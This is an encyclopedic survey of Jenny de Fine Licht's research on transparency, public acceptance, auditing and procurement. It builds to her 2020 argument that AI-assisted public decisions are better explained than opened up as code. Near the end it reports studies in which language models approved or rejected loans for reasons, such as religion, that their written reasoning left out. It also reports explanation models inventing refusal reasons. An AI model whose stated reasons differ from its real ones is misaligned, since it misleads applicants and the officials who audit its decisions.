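# Jenny de Fine Licht: research on transparency, legitimacy and AI in public decisions

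## Her career and the question she studies

Jenny de Fine Licht is professor of public administration at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and deputy head of its School of Public Administration. She trained as a political scientist. She mainly studies transparency in public decision-making, and much of her research is on whether openness makes people more willing to accept what public authorities decide. Her university staff page, updated in September 2026, also lists hard decisions, trust, auditing and the location of public services among her interests. In 2020 she and Karl de Fine Licht extended the question about openness to decisions made with artificial intelligence.

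Reformers have often assumed that openness wins people over. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) used the European Union as an example in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, a draft for a workshop in Paris. For decades European citizens had let their governments hand powers to common institutions without much protest. That changed with the Maastricht Treaty of 1991. Danish voters rejected it in a referendum, French voters nearly did, and trust in the EU institutions fell in many countries. The EU responded by publishing votes in the Council of Ministers, giving wider access to documents and broadcasting ministers' meetings on the web. De Fine Licht and Naurin thought it hard to say whether this had worked, because too many other things could have changed public opinion in the same years. Continuing trouble with treaty ratifications gave no sign that the old consensus had returned.

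They also saw a gap in the research. Scholars had studied at length how openness changes officials' behaviour, for instance whether it reduces corruption, but had paid much less attention to the public's attitudes. Yet the hope of winning public acceptance seemed to be driving much of the reform.

### Perceived legitimacy and the kinds of transparency

Perceived legitimacy is the public's judgement that a decision, a procedure or a decision-maker deserves acceptance or trust. De Fine Licht and Naurin, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, describe it as a belief that the people appointed to decide have the right to do so and that others should accept the result. Governments value this belief because people who hold it are more likely to follow decisions voluntarily. Obedience alone does not prove that people hold it, since they may only fear getting caught. Trust is closely related but distinct,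 because a resident can have little faith in the local council and still think it had the right to decide.

Normative legitimacy, by contrast, concerns whether a decision is in fact justified, by whatever moral or democratic standard one thinks correct. If a council rigged a procedure and persuaded everyone it was fair, its decision would have high perceived legitimacy but no normative legitimacy. If openness exposes corruption, public acceptance will probably fall, but de Fine Licht and Naurin note that such a fall may be highly valuable from a normative point of view. A finding that transparency lowers acceptance is therefore not, by itself, an argument for secrecy. In her doctoral dissertation, *Magic wand or Pandora's box?* (2014), de Fine Licht expressly sets aside the claim that transparency is a fundamental democratic value and examines only its effects on opinion.

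An authority can be open about its decisions, its reasons and its decision-making process. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It is not over until it is over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) uses a school closure as an example of what de Fine Licht calls hard decisions, which go against the interests of a substantial group. Suppose that a municipality closes a village school. It can publish the decision itself, which is that the school shuts in June and the pupils move to the next town. It could hardly keep this secret, since the parents will notice. It can also publish its reasons, such as that pupil numbers have halved and the roof needs replacing, and name the committee responsible for the choice. And it can open up the process by letting residents attend the meetings, read the drafts and find out which other schools the committee considered closing.

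De Fine Licht and Naurin borrow two terms from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. Transparency in rationale means telling the public the reasons for a decision and who is accountable for it, while transparency in process means letting the public see how the decision was made. The distinction matters because a council can explain its decisions carefully and still keep every meeting closed. By their account, the Swedish parliament often works in roughly this way. The parties settle the votes beforehand, in committee or in closed negotiations, and the open debate in the chamber is meant to persuade those watching.

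An authority can open its process while the work is going on or release the record afterwards. The 2010 draft uses "fishbowl transparency", a phrase from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, for the first of these. De Fine Licht's later co-authored work uses the phrase for full transparency, or openness about both the reasons and the process. De Fine Licht and Naurin treat openness as an ordinal scale, on which the steps have an order but no common size. Publishing how ministers voted may well affect the public quite differently from broadcasting their debates.

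Who releases the information also matters. An authority that controls the release can tidy up the material first or move the real discussion elsewhere. Margot Wallström, a former European commissioner, remarked that "we are gaining weight" after television cameras entered the Council's meetings, because long private lunches now preceded them. Sweden has had a constitutional principle of public access since the eighteenth century, which seems to have led officials to prefer talking to writing. A Swedish commission that investigated the country's Cold War cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important documents because they were not in the Stockholm archives. Releases by reporters or whistleblowers are more credible because the authority has more difficulty preparing for them, though they are also less likely to make it look good.

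With these distinctions in place, de Fine Licht and Naurin can say more exactly why openness might raise perceived legitimacy. They draw on three bodies of theory, which disagree about what kind of openness should do the work:

- Agency theory treats citizens as principals who have delegated power to agents they cannot fully observe. Seeing the agents at work reduces the uncertainty. Reasons given afterwards count for little here, because a rational citizen can dismiss them as cheap talk.
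- Deliberative theory assumes that people take stated reasons as sincere and judge their quality. A parent might be convinced by the figures on pupil numbers, or might at least come to respect the other side's case. An explanation can achieve this even if the meetings were closed.
- Procedural justice theory holds that people accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Openness lets them see that it was fair, and a careful explanation can itself be a form of respect. De Fine Licht and Naurin add, a little uncomfortably, that the mere impression of openness would be enough for part of this effect.

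If people dismiss an explanation as empty talk, the municipality has to open its meetings to gain any acceptance. If they think the explanation is sincere, the municipality may gain most of the available acceptance by explaining itself well. Openness may also backfire. The public may see bargaining that it finds distasteful. It may also suspect that officials posture and conform when they are being watched, and so trust their decision less. Theory alone does not settle which of these effects is stronger, so de Fine Licht tried to find out by experiment in her doctoral work.

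### Doctorate, posts and collaborators

De Fine Licht defended her dissertation at Gothenburg's Department of Political Science on 19 September 2014. It consists of an introductory chapter and five papers, each based on an experiment with invented scenarios. She had published the earliest paper in 2011. She concludes that the answer to the question in the dissertation's title is somewhere in between.

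She later moved to the School of Public Administration at the same university. Since 2018, the School has hosted a project she led on how politicians' explanations affect people's willingness to accept difficult decisions, according to the University of Gothenburg's project page, *Justifying hard decisions*. She became deputy head, with responsibility for education, in January 2022, according to the Swedish version of the university's *Jenny de Fine Licht* page. An author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Jenny de Fine Licht* page describes her as an associate professor. It appears with notes on David Karlsson and Louise Skoog, her co-authors on *Location of Public Services* (2024). The university now lists her as professor.

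Much of this work is collaborative, and four names recur in the work on transparency and acceptance. Daniel Naurin, who was at Gothenburg at the time of the 2010 draft, studies openness and its effects on those in power. In earlier work, he and a co-author found that a free press does more to curb corruption than disclosure rules that authorities carry out themselves. He and de Fine Licht published a chapter on open procedures in 2015 and a handbook entry on transparency in 2016.

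In his 2011 research plan, *Good Losers in Democracy*, Peter Esaiasson, a professor of political science at Gothenburg, asks how willing citizens are to accept decisions that go against them and to stay loyal to the democratic state afterwards. One of his five test situations is the siting of public facilities. He also proposes to test whether people who dislike an outcome look for faults in the procedure to justify their reaction. Their sense of unfairness would then be a result of losing rather than a cause of their anger. If this holds widely, opening the meetings about a school closure will do little to win acceptance from the parents at that school. Esaiasson has written with de Fine Licht on hard decisions since 2018.

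Mikael Gilljam had worked with Esaiasson on decisions that affect whole groups, where fair procedure seems to matter less than in individual cases. They wrote two papers with de Fine Licht and Naurin. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011) is a working paper on an experiment that compares open and closed-door decision-making. The other, a 2014 article in *Governance*, became part of de Fine Licht's dissertation. She wrote the 2020 article about AI, published in *AI & Society*, with Karl de Fine Licht.

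### Auditing and procurement

In her first years at the School, de Fine Licht often wrote about how governments check on their own administration, a fairly different subject from public opinion. The background is New Public Management, a reform agenda of the 1980s and 1990s that made the public sector focus more on efficiency and quality assurance. Auditing and transparency both serve as a kind of policing where direct steering or trust is lacking. In *The role of transparency in auditing*, de Fine Licht (2019) observed that scholars constantly mention the two together but seldom ask how they are related.

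She answers that transparency can be both an effect of auditing and a prerequisite for it. Writers on auditing tend to stress the effect and justify audits by the openness they bring, while writers on transparency more often stress the prerequisite, since auditors need access to records. To make the concept more precise, she distinguishes "raw transparency" from "refined transparency". On a natural reading, a municipality's unsorted invoices would be raw and an auditor's published report on them would be refined. Such a distinction would be useful well beyond auditing, because the word "transparency" is commonly used both for releasing a mass of records and for giving people something they can understand.

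With the political scientist Jon Pierre, she studied auditing and reporting, including how national audit offices manage their autonomy and impact. The heads of Swedish government agencies, known as director generals, must report to the government on how their agencies perform, and critics complain that this creates a heavy administrative burden. The clearest empirical result comes from *Influence as the key to consent?* (de Fine Licht and Pierre, 2019), which surveyed nearly all of the director generals. Those who felt able to influence their agency's goals and indicators were significantly more willing to consent to the reporting requirements.

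This is her usual question, applied to acceptance by senior officials instead of citizens. De Fine Licht and Pierre suggest that a more participatory process might increase consent. The near-complete sample is a strength, but the same people reported both their influence and their consent in one survey. A director general who gets on well with the ministry might give favourable answers about both. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that influence produces consent, but does not establish it.

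In a much larger study, *Lights on the shadows of public procurement* (2020), de Fine Licht worked with Monika Bauhr, Agnes Czibik and Mihály Fazekas to examine more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. They measured the risk of corruption rather than public acceptance, so in the 2010 draft's terms, this is research on the people being watched.

The researchers described their method in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017), a summary written before the final article came out. They took the contracts from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's online journal of public tenders. Nobody can observe corruption directly on this scale, so they used single bidding as a proxy, because a tender that attracts only one bid is suspicious in a market with several possible suppliers. They then counted how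 much information each buyer had published, using three indexes. One covered the call for tenders, including the selection method, the expected duration of the contract and a precise description of the product. Another covered the notice published after the award, including the winner's name and the final value. A general index added the two together. The researchers then estimated how each index was related to single bidding.

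Each additional item of information published was associated with a drop in single bidding of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this seems small, but contracts with a single bidder cost on average 7.1% more than others. If buyers across Europe published five more of the ten or so items considered, single bidding would fall by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers roughly estimate that this would save €3.6 to 6.3 billion a year across the EU.

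Information published in the call for tenders had a significant effect, but the researchers detected none from information released after the award. They attribute the difference to who can use the information. A rival firm that reads a clear call can bid or spot problems with the terms, while a notice about a finished contract mainly informs a wider public that has less knowledge and fewer resources to act on it.

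Voters still mattered to some degree. The researchers used a European survey in which people said what they would do if their preferred party were involved in a major corruption case. In regions where more people said they would vote for another party, openness in the call for tenders was associated with a larger decline in single bidding.

The link between fuller notices and more competition may not be causal. A buyer who wants honest competition may write fuller notices and also attract more bidders for other reasons, such as a good reputation among suppliers. Single bidding can also have innocent causes. But a generally honest buyer would presumably be thorough in both kinds of notice, and only the information published before the award was associated with more competition, which makes the buyer's honesty a somewhat less likely explanation.

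## The doctoral experiments, 2011 to 2014

In *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?*, de Fine Licht says it is conventional wisdom among reformers that openness wins public trust. She objects that theorists had done little to explain why this should be true, and that there was scant evidence for it. She tested the belief with five vignette experiments, in which participants read different versions of a short invented story about a decision and then answered the same questions. The versions differed in how open the decision-makers were.

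Two of the studies had already produced preliminary results when de Fine Licht and Naurin wrote their 2010 draft for the Paris workshop. Most of the draft lists ways openness might raise or lower perceived legitimacy, and the part on lowering it is much longer. A later version appeared as the book chapter *Open Decision-Making Procedures and Public Legitimacy* (2015).

### Four mechanisms and how they can fail

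In the dissertation, de Fine Licht identifies four main mechanisms by which openness could make people more accepting and trusting. The 2020 article on AI discusses them again. Most of the reasons why these mechanisms might fail come from the 2010 draft.

Openness may improve decisions, and people may then trust the authority because it governs better. When the US Congress began to publish how members voted in committee, for example, attendance roughly doubled. But politicians may also perform for the public when it is watching. In a model by the political scientist David Stasavage, representatives who decide in public use their votes to signal loyalty to their constituents and ignore what they privately know about the policy. The public realises this and stops learning anything from their positions. Exposing misconduct can also reduce trust in an authority. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite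 a comparison of countries which found that, where corruption was more common, greater transparency went with lower trust in institutions.

People also tend to think that openness is fairer than secrecy, so an open authority may gain some approval before anyone has looked at what it does. It can lose approval once people do look. The draft gives the example of a British proposal to put cameras in operating theatres. Surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them on learning that operations often take place to loud rock music, although the music may help a surgeon concentrate for eight hours. Similarly, people who imagine officials carefully comparing all the policy options may be dismayed to find them muddling through.

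A third possibility is that openness helps people understand a decision and those who made it, though they may dislike what they learn. On one reading of the EU's troubles in the 1990s, Europeans had suddenly noticed how much power their governments had already handed over. If so, de Fine Licht and Naurin write, further transparency reforms would be like putting out a fire with gasoline. People may also fail to gain that understanding, because those who already dislike a politician tend to read new information as confirming their view.

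Finally, openness may make people feel that they can hold decision-makers to account. But they need a way to act on what they learn, and an election every few years gives them only a crude one. Otherwise they may feel more powerless than before. De Fine Licht and Naurin point to research on letting people speak before a decision, where "voice with little influence produces more negative reactions than no voice". Governments can also use openness to pass work back to the public. The United States, for example, made car manufacturers publish the risk of their cars rolling over and left buyers to judge it, instead of setting a safety standard. Some people will welcome the choice, but others will feel that they elected a government to make it for them.

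### The school conference

The study with Naurin, Esaiasson and Gilljam most directly compares explaining a decision with opening up the process. Upper secondary school students read about a school conference where representatives of the students and teachers met with the principal to decide on the rules for mobile phones in classrooms and the right to make formal complaints against teachers. Each participant read one of five versions, assigned at random.

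| Version | Reasons given | Students could watch by web camera | Extract from the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | None |
| Closed, with reasons | Yes | No | None |
| Open, nothing shown | Yes | Yes | None |
| Open, reasoned debate | Yes | Yes | Respectful argument about common interests |
| Open, bargaining | Yes | Yes | Demands and threats |

In the reasoned debate, the representatives conceded good points to one another and were open to persuasion. In the bargaining version, they stated positions and tried to reach a deal. All participants then judged how fair the procedure was.

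They rated the fully closed conference as less fair than any other version. They rated the open conference with a reasoned debate as fairer than both closed versions and the open version in which they saw none of the debate. Ratings did not differ significantly among the closed conference with reasons, the open one with nothing shown and the open one with bargaining. The 2010 draft gives no participant numbers or effect sizes for these results, so they show the order of the ratings but not how large the differences were.

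In their 2011 working paper, de Fine Licht and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can significantly improve legitimacy just by carefully explaining, afterwards, what they decided behind closed doors. Opening the process works better only if the public then sees something close to the ideal of respectful and rational argument. This finding is a problem for agency theory, which gives such explanations little weight. But the students in the experiment had no history with the invented representatives and no particular reason to suspect them of lying. People who have dealt with a real council for twenty years may be harder to convince, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of explanations somewhat.

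Of the three open versions, the one with a web camera and no extract is closest to ordinary life, in which a council broadcasts its meetings and hardly anyone watches. Students who knew they could watch did not rate the procedure detectably higher than those who received only an explanation.

An early version of the study had the title "Laws, Sausages and Legitimacy", after the remark that laws and sausages lose our respect once we know how they are made. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that the remark probably belongs to John Godfrey Saxe, an American lawyer and poet, though it is usually credited to Bismarck. The bargaining version tested this idea. Bargaining removed the advantage of openness, but the students who read the threats did not rate the procedure significantly lower than those who had only heard the reasons.

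The claim that the quality of the debate made the difference is less secure. The reasoned debate did better than the closed conference with reasons and the bargaining did not, but the draft reports no significant difference between the two debates. The students who read the reasoned debate also read more good arguments than anyone else, so they may have responded to the arguments rather than to the openness of the meeting. If so, a fuller explanation after a closed meeting might have worked as well.

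### Decisions about life and health

For her 2011 article in *Scandinavian Political Studies*, de Fine Licht chose a subject with higher stakes than mobile phone rules for students. She recruited ordinary citizens to read a newspaper article about health authorities that had decided to stop funding in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. In some versions doctors made the decision and in others politicians did, with or without first consulting a panel of citizens. The articles also presented the decision in a positive or a negative light. A control group read about the decision but not about who had made it or how.

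Afterwards, the control group had the most trust in health care institutions, significantly more than even the group that read a favourable article about a decision involving citizens. This went against much of the writing on health care priorities, which recommends making such choices explicitly to win public support. The conference paper's title referred to "the negative effect" of transparency, but the published title changed this to "the potentially negative effect".

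De Fine Licht and Naurin explain the result with a theory of taboo trade-offs by Alan Page Fiske and Philip Tetlock. According to the theory, people organise social life in four basic spheres, each with its own standard of fairness: sharing within a community, rank, returning favours equally, and market prices. A choice between two things in the same sphere can be painful, even tragic, but it makes sense to people. Things in different spheres have no common measure, and people find it offensive to choose between them openly. Spending on road safety, for instance, implies some limit on what a society will pay to save a life, and few people want to hear an official name the figure. Authorities have to make such choices anyway because resources are scarce, and Fiske and Tetlock conclude that they must make them implicitly to avoid moral distress. Their definition of a taboo trade-off requires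 it to be explicit, so in their theory openness causes the offence.

The theory fits the health care experiment only loosely. The control group also read about the decision, so its members knew that IVF patients had lost out to adolescents in psychiatric care. They were not given a description of the people and the procedure involved. Perhaps picturing a committee making the trade-off makes it more vivid. But participants who read the description may also have disliked the idea of politicians, or even doctors, ranking patients, while the control group could imagine someone better doing it. A choice between two groups of patients is also arguably tragic rather than taboo, unless the reader thinks mainly of the budget behind it.

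A second paper on health care, still a manuscript at the time of the defence, deals with public trust in priority-setting. The school and health care studies differed in almost everything, including their participants and questions, so it was hard to attribute the contrast in their results to the subject of the decision. De Fine Licht therefore compared two policy areas in one experiment with 1,032 participants, reported in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014). She found that openness could increase acceptance of political decisions but that the effect depended on the policy area. Giving reasons for decisions could bring the benefits of openness while avoiding its possible drawbacks.

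The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) described the two scenarios. In one, an authority closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation. In the other, an authority built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. The decision-makers either gave no explanation, explained their reasons afterwards, or opened the whole process. Participants said how fair they found the decision and whether they would accept it or protest. When the process was fully open, they accepted the library closure even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, they were more willing to protest when the process was fully open and less willing when they were given only the reasons.

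This study is better evidence than the health care study that the effect of transparency depends on the policy area, but it used only one story for each area. A library closure and a choice of road barriers differ in more than whether lives are at stake. By the IBM Center's account, the most open version also involved the public while the decision was being made, which would mix openness with participation. The Center also reports de Fine Licht as saying that some transparency is always better than none, which is hard to reconcile with the health care study, where the people who knew least about the procedure were the most trusting. In both studies, full openness worked less well for decisions where lives are at stake, but it is much less clear whether it is worse than no transparency.

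Another group's work suggests that better understanding is not enough to overcome the problem. Bocconi University's *When policy transparency pays* describes an experiment in which people read about a policy and then said whether they would pay a tax to support it. More transparency always improved their understanding, as the third mechanism predicts, but it made them more willing to comply only when the policy concerned secular values.

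### Real openness and the impression of it

In the remaining paper, *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht separated how open a decision-making process was from how open people thought it was. Among her 1,099 participants, those who thought the process was transparent judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression depended largely on cues, such as a statement about the process from an outside source, rather than on how open it actually was. She found no direct effect of actual transparency on acceptance.

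She concluded that it is difficult to make people accept decisions through transparency reforms. A council might open every meeting and gain nothing because the local newspaper calls it secretive, and a friendly remark could help a council that hides a good deal. The finding also casts doubt on the link between perceived openness and acceptance, because researchers can randomly assign people a text but not an impression. Someone who likes a decision may for that reason think the authority made it more openly.

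### The 28 experiments on winning and losing

Esaiasson and Gilljam, her co-authors on the school study, were meanwhile working on this last possibility with Mikael Persson and the psychologist Torun Lindholm. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments on how much the procedure matters compared with outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision goes the way the person wanted. In it they thank de Fine Licht for comments and help with collecting the data. She had cited an early version of the work in *Transparency actually*.

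The researchers first asked participants for their views on an issue, such as whether schools should ban religious symbols. Participants then learned what the decision was and whether citizens, politicians or experts had made it. They rated how fairly the decision had been made and how willing they were to accept it.

The researchers recruited 312 adults from travellers at Gothenburg's central station. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by experts, and perceived fairness had an effect of 0.378 on acceptance. The researchers multiplied these figures to get the referendum's indirect effect on acceptance through perceived fairness, 0.108, then added a small negative direct effect for a total of 0.097. The same calculation for outcome favourability gives 0.397. A favourable outcome therefore had about four times the effect of a referendum, which the researchers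 consider probably the most effective procedure a government can offer.

Outcome favourability had a significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 main experiments, and the procedure did in seven of them. In 25 of the 27, people also judged the procedure to be fairer when they had got what they wanted. In the last experiment, which used a random sample of Swedish adults and a current national controversy, a local ban on begging, the procedure had no significant total effect.

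Nine of the main experiments tested more than reactions to a story. The researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, and had each class decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Other students had answered questions about the same choice as an invented scenario, which makes it possible to see what the invention does:

| Decision | Procedures compared | Participants | Effect of procedure | Effect of outcome |
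|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols, scenario | Referendum or experts | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Charity or party, scenario | Direct vote or experts | 57 students | −0.010 (not significant) | 0.508 |
| Charity or party, real money | Direct vote or experts | 202 students | 0.039 (not significant) | 0.176 |
| Charity or party, real money | Direct vote or experts | 214 students | −0.040 (not significant) | 0.262 |
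| Ban on begging, scenario | Referendum or council | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

With real money, the effect of winning was only about a third to a half as large as in the written scenario. The scenario group was small, and the classes with real money had first discussed the choice for about twenty minutes, which may have made losing less disappointing. Still, people evidently react somewhat differently to an invented decision than to one they have to live with, so effect sizes in vignette experiments, including de Fine Licht's, are a poor guide to those in real politics. The ranking of effects was more consistent, since winning mattered more than the procedure in both settings.

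None of the 28 experiments varied whether decision-makers explained themselves, so they do not directly test her most useful finding. Some test questions similar to her others. Whether people voted openly or in secret made no significant difference to acceptance, either in a scenario or with real money. In another experiment, 147 students did not rate a referendum as significantly fairer when the public debate before it was calm rather than spiteful. This is another reason to be cautious about the school study's finding on reasoned debate, although the students in that study were judging their representatives rather than the general public.

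The school study measured how fair people thought a procedure was. Esaiasson and colleagues found that procedures affected this in 19 of their 27 main experiments, so their results give little reason to doubt that an explanation makes a closed decision seem fairer. The dissertation's case is weak on whether seeming fairer also wins over people who wanted a different decision. The library experiment offers some support for this, but *Transparency actually* found no direct effect of real openness, and the 28 experiments suggest that any gain would be small compared with the effect of losing. A municipality that explains why it is cutting a service can reasonably hope that residents will think it behaved decently, but it has little reason to expect many of them to stop opposing the cut.

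Participants in all of these experiments answered questions about one decision, on one occasion. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the long term, even if they do little for any particular decision. A vignette experiment cannot show whether an authority that explains its decisions over many years gains trust that no single explanation can produce.

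## The 2020 argument about AI: explain decisions, do not open the code

De Fine Licht's experiments suggested that explaining a decision can increase public acceptance about as much as opening up the process. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (2020), she and Karl de Fine Licht, who works on science, technology and society at Chalmers University of Technology, argue that this also holds when a computer does much of the deciding. If the goal is perceived legitimacy, they write, authorities should by default have AI systems provide explanations of their decisions rather than open the code to the public.

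The article is theoretical and contains no new data. It combines research on how people judge authorities with research on algorithms, which had mostly focused on whether transparency makes automated decisions fairer or more reliable. The two authors use "AI" to mean machine learning and predictive analytics, and they cover its use both in setting policy and in deciding the rights and burdens of individual citizens.

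### What full transparency would require

The 2020 paper defines transparency broadly. An organisation becomes more transparent when one actor makes the organisation's workings or performance available to another by some means. For example, a government becomes more transparent if it publishes the source code of a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend.

They treat openness about the decision, the reasons and the process as steps on one scale, since it is hard to show people a process without also showing them the reasons. This is true of a meeting, where anyone who watches the whole debate hears the arguments, but less true of machine learning. An authority could publish every number in a neural network without giving anything a citizen would recognise as a reason.

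The article divides an AI decision into three phases: goal-setting, coding and implementation. Suppose an authority wants a system to choose which buildings to renovate first. In the goal-setting phase, decision-makers choose the factors the system should use, such as when each building was last renovated and which renovation would be most cost-effective. These factors can conflict, so decision-makers must also decide how much weight to give each one. Such choices are often highly political. Full transparency would mean letting the public follow these deliberations.

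In the coding phase, programmers choose and clean the data, and someone has to decide how accurate the system should be and whether its accuracy may differ between groups. Few politicians can read code, so they depend heavily on the programmers. In this phase, the authority would have to publish the programmers' deliberations and the data they used to train and test the system.

In the implementation phase, the system ranks the buildings, and an official usually makes the formal decision. The authority would now have to publish the source code and records of how officials use the system. The phases also affect one another. If the system neglects poor neighbourhoods, for instance, the authority may have to revise the weights or the data.

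An authority that gave only reasons would publish much less. It would explain, for example, why it put cost ahead of age and why a particular school had to wait.

### Four arguments for openness

De Fine Licht and her co-author thought nobody had fully made the case for full transparency, so they made it themselves before rejecting it. The four arguments they gave for full transparency match the four mechanisms in her dissertation: better decisions, public understanding, accountability and fairness.

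The 2020 paper argues that code simple enough for the public to understand would lead to worse decisions, because it would be easier to game and would give companies less incentive to innovate. This is a reply to the argument that decisions may improve because politicians and programmers will work for the common good if they know the public is watching. Publicity would also make discussions before decisions more guarded, because people in front of an audience find it hard to change their minds or ask questions that seem stupid, and AI is complicated enough that decision-makers have many such questions. A faulty system can also do harm quickly, so those in charge must be able to adjust it without first worrying about how this looks to voters.

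The point about guarded discussion is stronger than the one about gaming. An applicant can game a system if she learns which facts count, and she may also learn that from a clear explanation of a refusal.

According to the 2020 argument, the records of all three phases would also contain too much information to help the public understand decisions, because people would struggle to find the relevant part. Officials and the public would both know this and adapt to it.

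The accountability argument is that people who can see what their representatives are doing will feel more in control. But people who believe real politics happens in secret may suspect the authority is hiding the "real code", or that the published version has a back door. The code may also be so complex that people feel less in control than before they saw it. The 2020 paper compares this to people with obesity who try to lose weight with conventional help from the health service and fail. They may feel less in control than when they still believed they only had to apply themselves.

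This reply applies almost as strongly to the paper's proposal to explain decisions. Someone who suspects the published code is fake has little reason to trust an official explanation either, and outside experts can at least test the code.

Finally, people may consider openness fair in itself, even if they cannot follow how a neural network reaches its result. The authors respond by citing experiments, including de Fine Licht's, in which openness did not reliably increase trust or acceptance. As in the 2010 draft, they warn that people may be disappointed to see officials muddle through. They extend this warning to code and data, but it is hard to see what would disappoint a citizen who cannot read them. The school study is a closer parallel, because the chance to watch had no detectable effect beyond that of an explanation.

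Under the 2020 argument, auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms may still need access to AI systems. Their access could improve decisions and thereby increase perceived legitimacy. Decision-makers may also need to know how their own systems work. In the terms of de Fine Licht's work on auditing, the experts would get the raw material and the public a refined version.

### The case for giving reasons

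In a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, an official types a claimant's details into a computer and announces, "Computer says no." The authors think this is funny because people expect officials to tell them at least the basic reason for a refusal. If the official turned the screen around to show the claimant a decision forest, an algorithm that combines many branching series of tests, the scene would only be more absurd, because he would have seen the process and still not know why he had been refused.

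They use a refused bank loan to show what should happen instead. The AI system reports that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral, because a given percentage of earlier customers with less collateral defaulted. The customer is 100 short, so she cannot have the loan. If she thinks this is unfair, she can present her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal. They focus mainly on public authorities, but they expect the argument to apply to private companies too.

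Explaining a decision is often harder than this example suggests. The example involves one rule with one threshold, but a machine-learning system may combine hundreds of facts about a customer, and someone then has to choose which ones to mention in the explanation.

De Fine Licht and her co-author expect reasons to work through the same four mechanisms as openness. A short explanation tells people who is responsible and for what, so they can react when something is obviously wrong and don't have to monitor the authority all the time. It is also easier to understand than a large number of records. Officials who know they will have to justify a decision are likely to weigh it more carefully, but can still speak freely before they make it. Giving reasons also shows respect, which may help people who lose to accept the result and move on. Esaiasson and colleagues' 28 experiments suggest that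 this last benefit would be small.

For this to work, a justification must at least be understandable and relevant to the decision. Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of a system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk, along with a peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' posts on Reddit. The applicants still relied on one another to work out how the department made its decisions. In connection with another of the department's tools, immigration lawyers and advocates had also complained about standardised refusals that made its decisions appear "very generic".

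People who discuss their visas on Reddit are probably more confused or aggrieved than most applicants, so the study does not show how common the problem is. But it fits the authors' view that publishing documents about a system does little to help someone who wants to know why her application failed.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Decision-makers may construct good-looking arguments after they have decided for other reasons. The authors call this window-dressing and acknowledge that looking at the process may be the only way to detect it. If so, their proposal removes the means of checking whether it works.

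They answer with research on lobbyists by Daniel Naurin, de Fine Licht's earlier co-author. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about invented scenarios and analysed previously confidential letters from business lobbyists. Even in private, the lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of politics and could not simply demand what suited them. The authors conclude that powerful people may not behave so differently behind the scenes, and that having to justify decisions has a good chance of keeping officials aware that they serve the public.

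This answer is fairly weak, since a lobbyist who makes a respectable argument in private may still be making it because a client pays. Naurin also found that the positive force of publicity seems to be overrated, which counts against the expectation that public justification improves decisions.

The same answer probably does not cover a machine's explanation of itself, a question the 2020 article does not consider. Lobbyists adapt because they have to persuade officials who will judge what they say, but a language model can produce a reasonable-sounding paragraph about a refused loan whether or not the reasons it gives contributed to the refusal.

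In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They had seven language models decide on loans, job candidates and university applicants. For the loans, they used 2,500 invented applications and had another model write two versions of each that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They looked for factors that significantly changed how often a model approved loans but appeared in its written reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

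In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications with identical finances that differed by a single sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debt. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Two other models favoured applications in formal language by 3.3 and 4.4 points, usually without mentioning the tone.

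These effects are small, and the models date from 2025. The researchers studied the models' reasoning, not letters to applicants, and some of the rewritten applications may have differed in more ways than intended. Still, the case is uncomfortably similar to the refused loan in the 2020 article. The customer would get a clear, relevant reason and could appeal to a clerk, but she would not know what to appeal against.

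Models' explanations still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how each of 18 models would decide a case, given that model's decision on a similar one. When the predictors also saw the model's explanation of its decision, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors, depending on which model gave the explanation. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

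Human officials are an imperfect standard too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. But an AI system may repeat the same error in every case an authority handles, while one official's blind spot affects only that official's cases.

An authority could instead calculate a score with a separate system and use a language model only to write up the reasons. Someone could then compare the text with the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) made this comparison for credit and similar decisions. Two small models were right only 71 to 76% of the time about whether a factor had counted for or against the person. If nothing seemed to support a refusal, a model sometimes invented a reason. More expensive models were more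 accurate.

Under American credit law, a lender that refuses credit must describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the regulator confirmed in 2022 that this applies to complex algorithms too (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The 2020 article says a justification must be understandable and relevant, but does not require it to be true. If it did, the proposal would also have to give auditors access to the system. They would not necessarily need to publish the code or even read it. Arcuschin and colleagues only had to change the applications and see what the models decided.

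### Publicity and public acceptance

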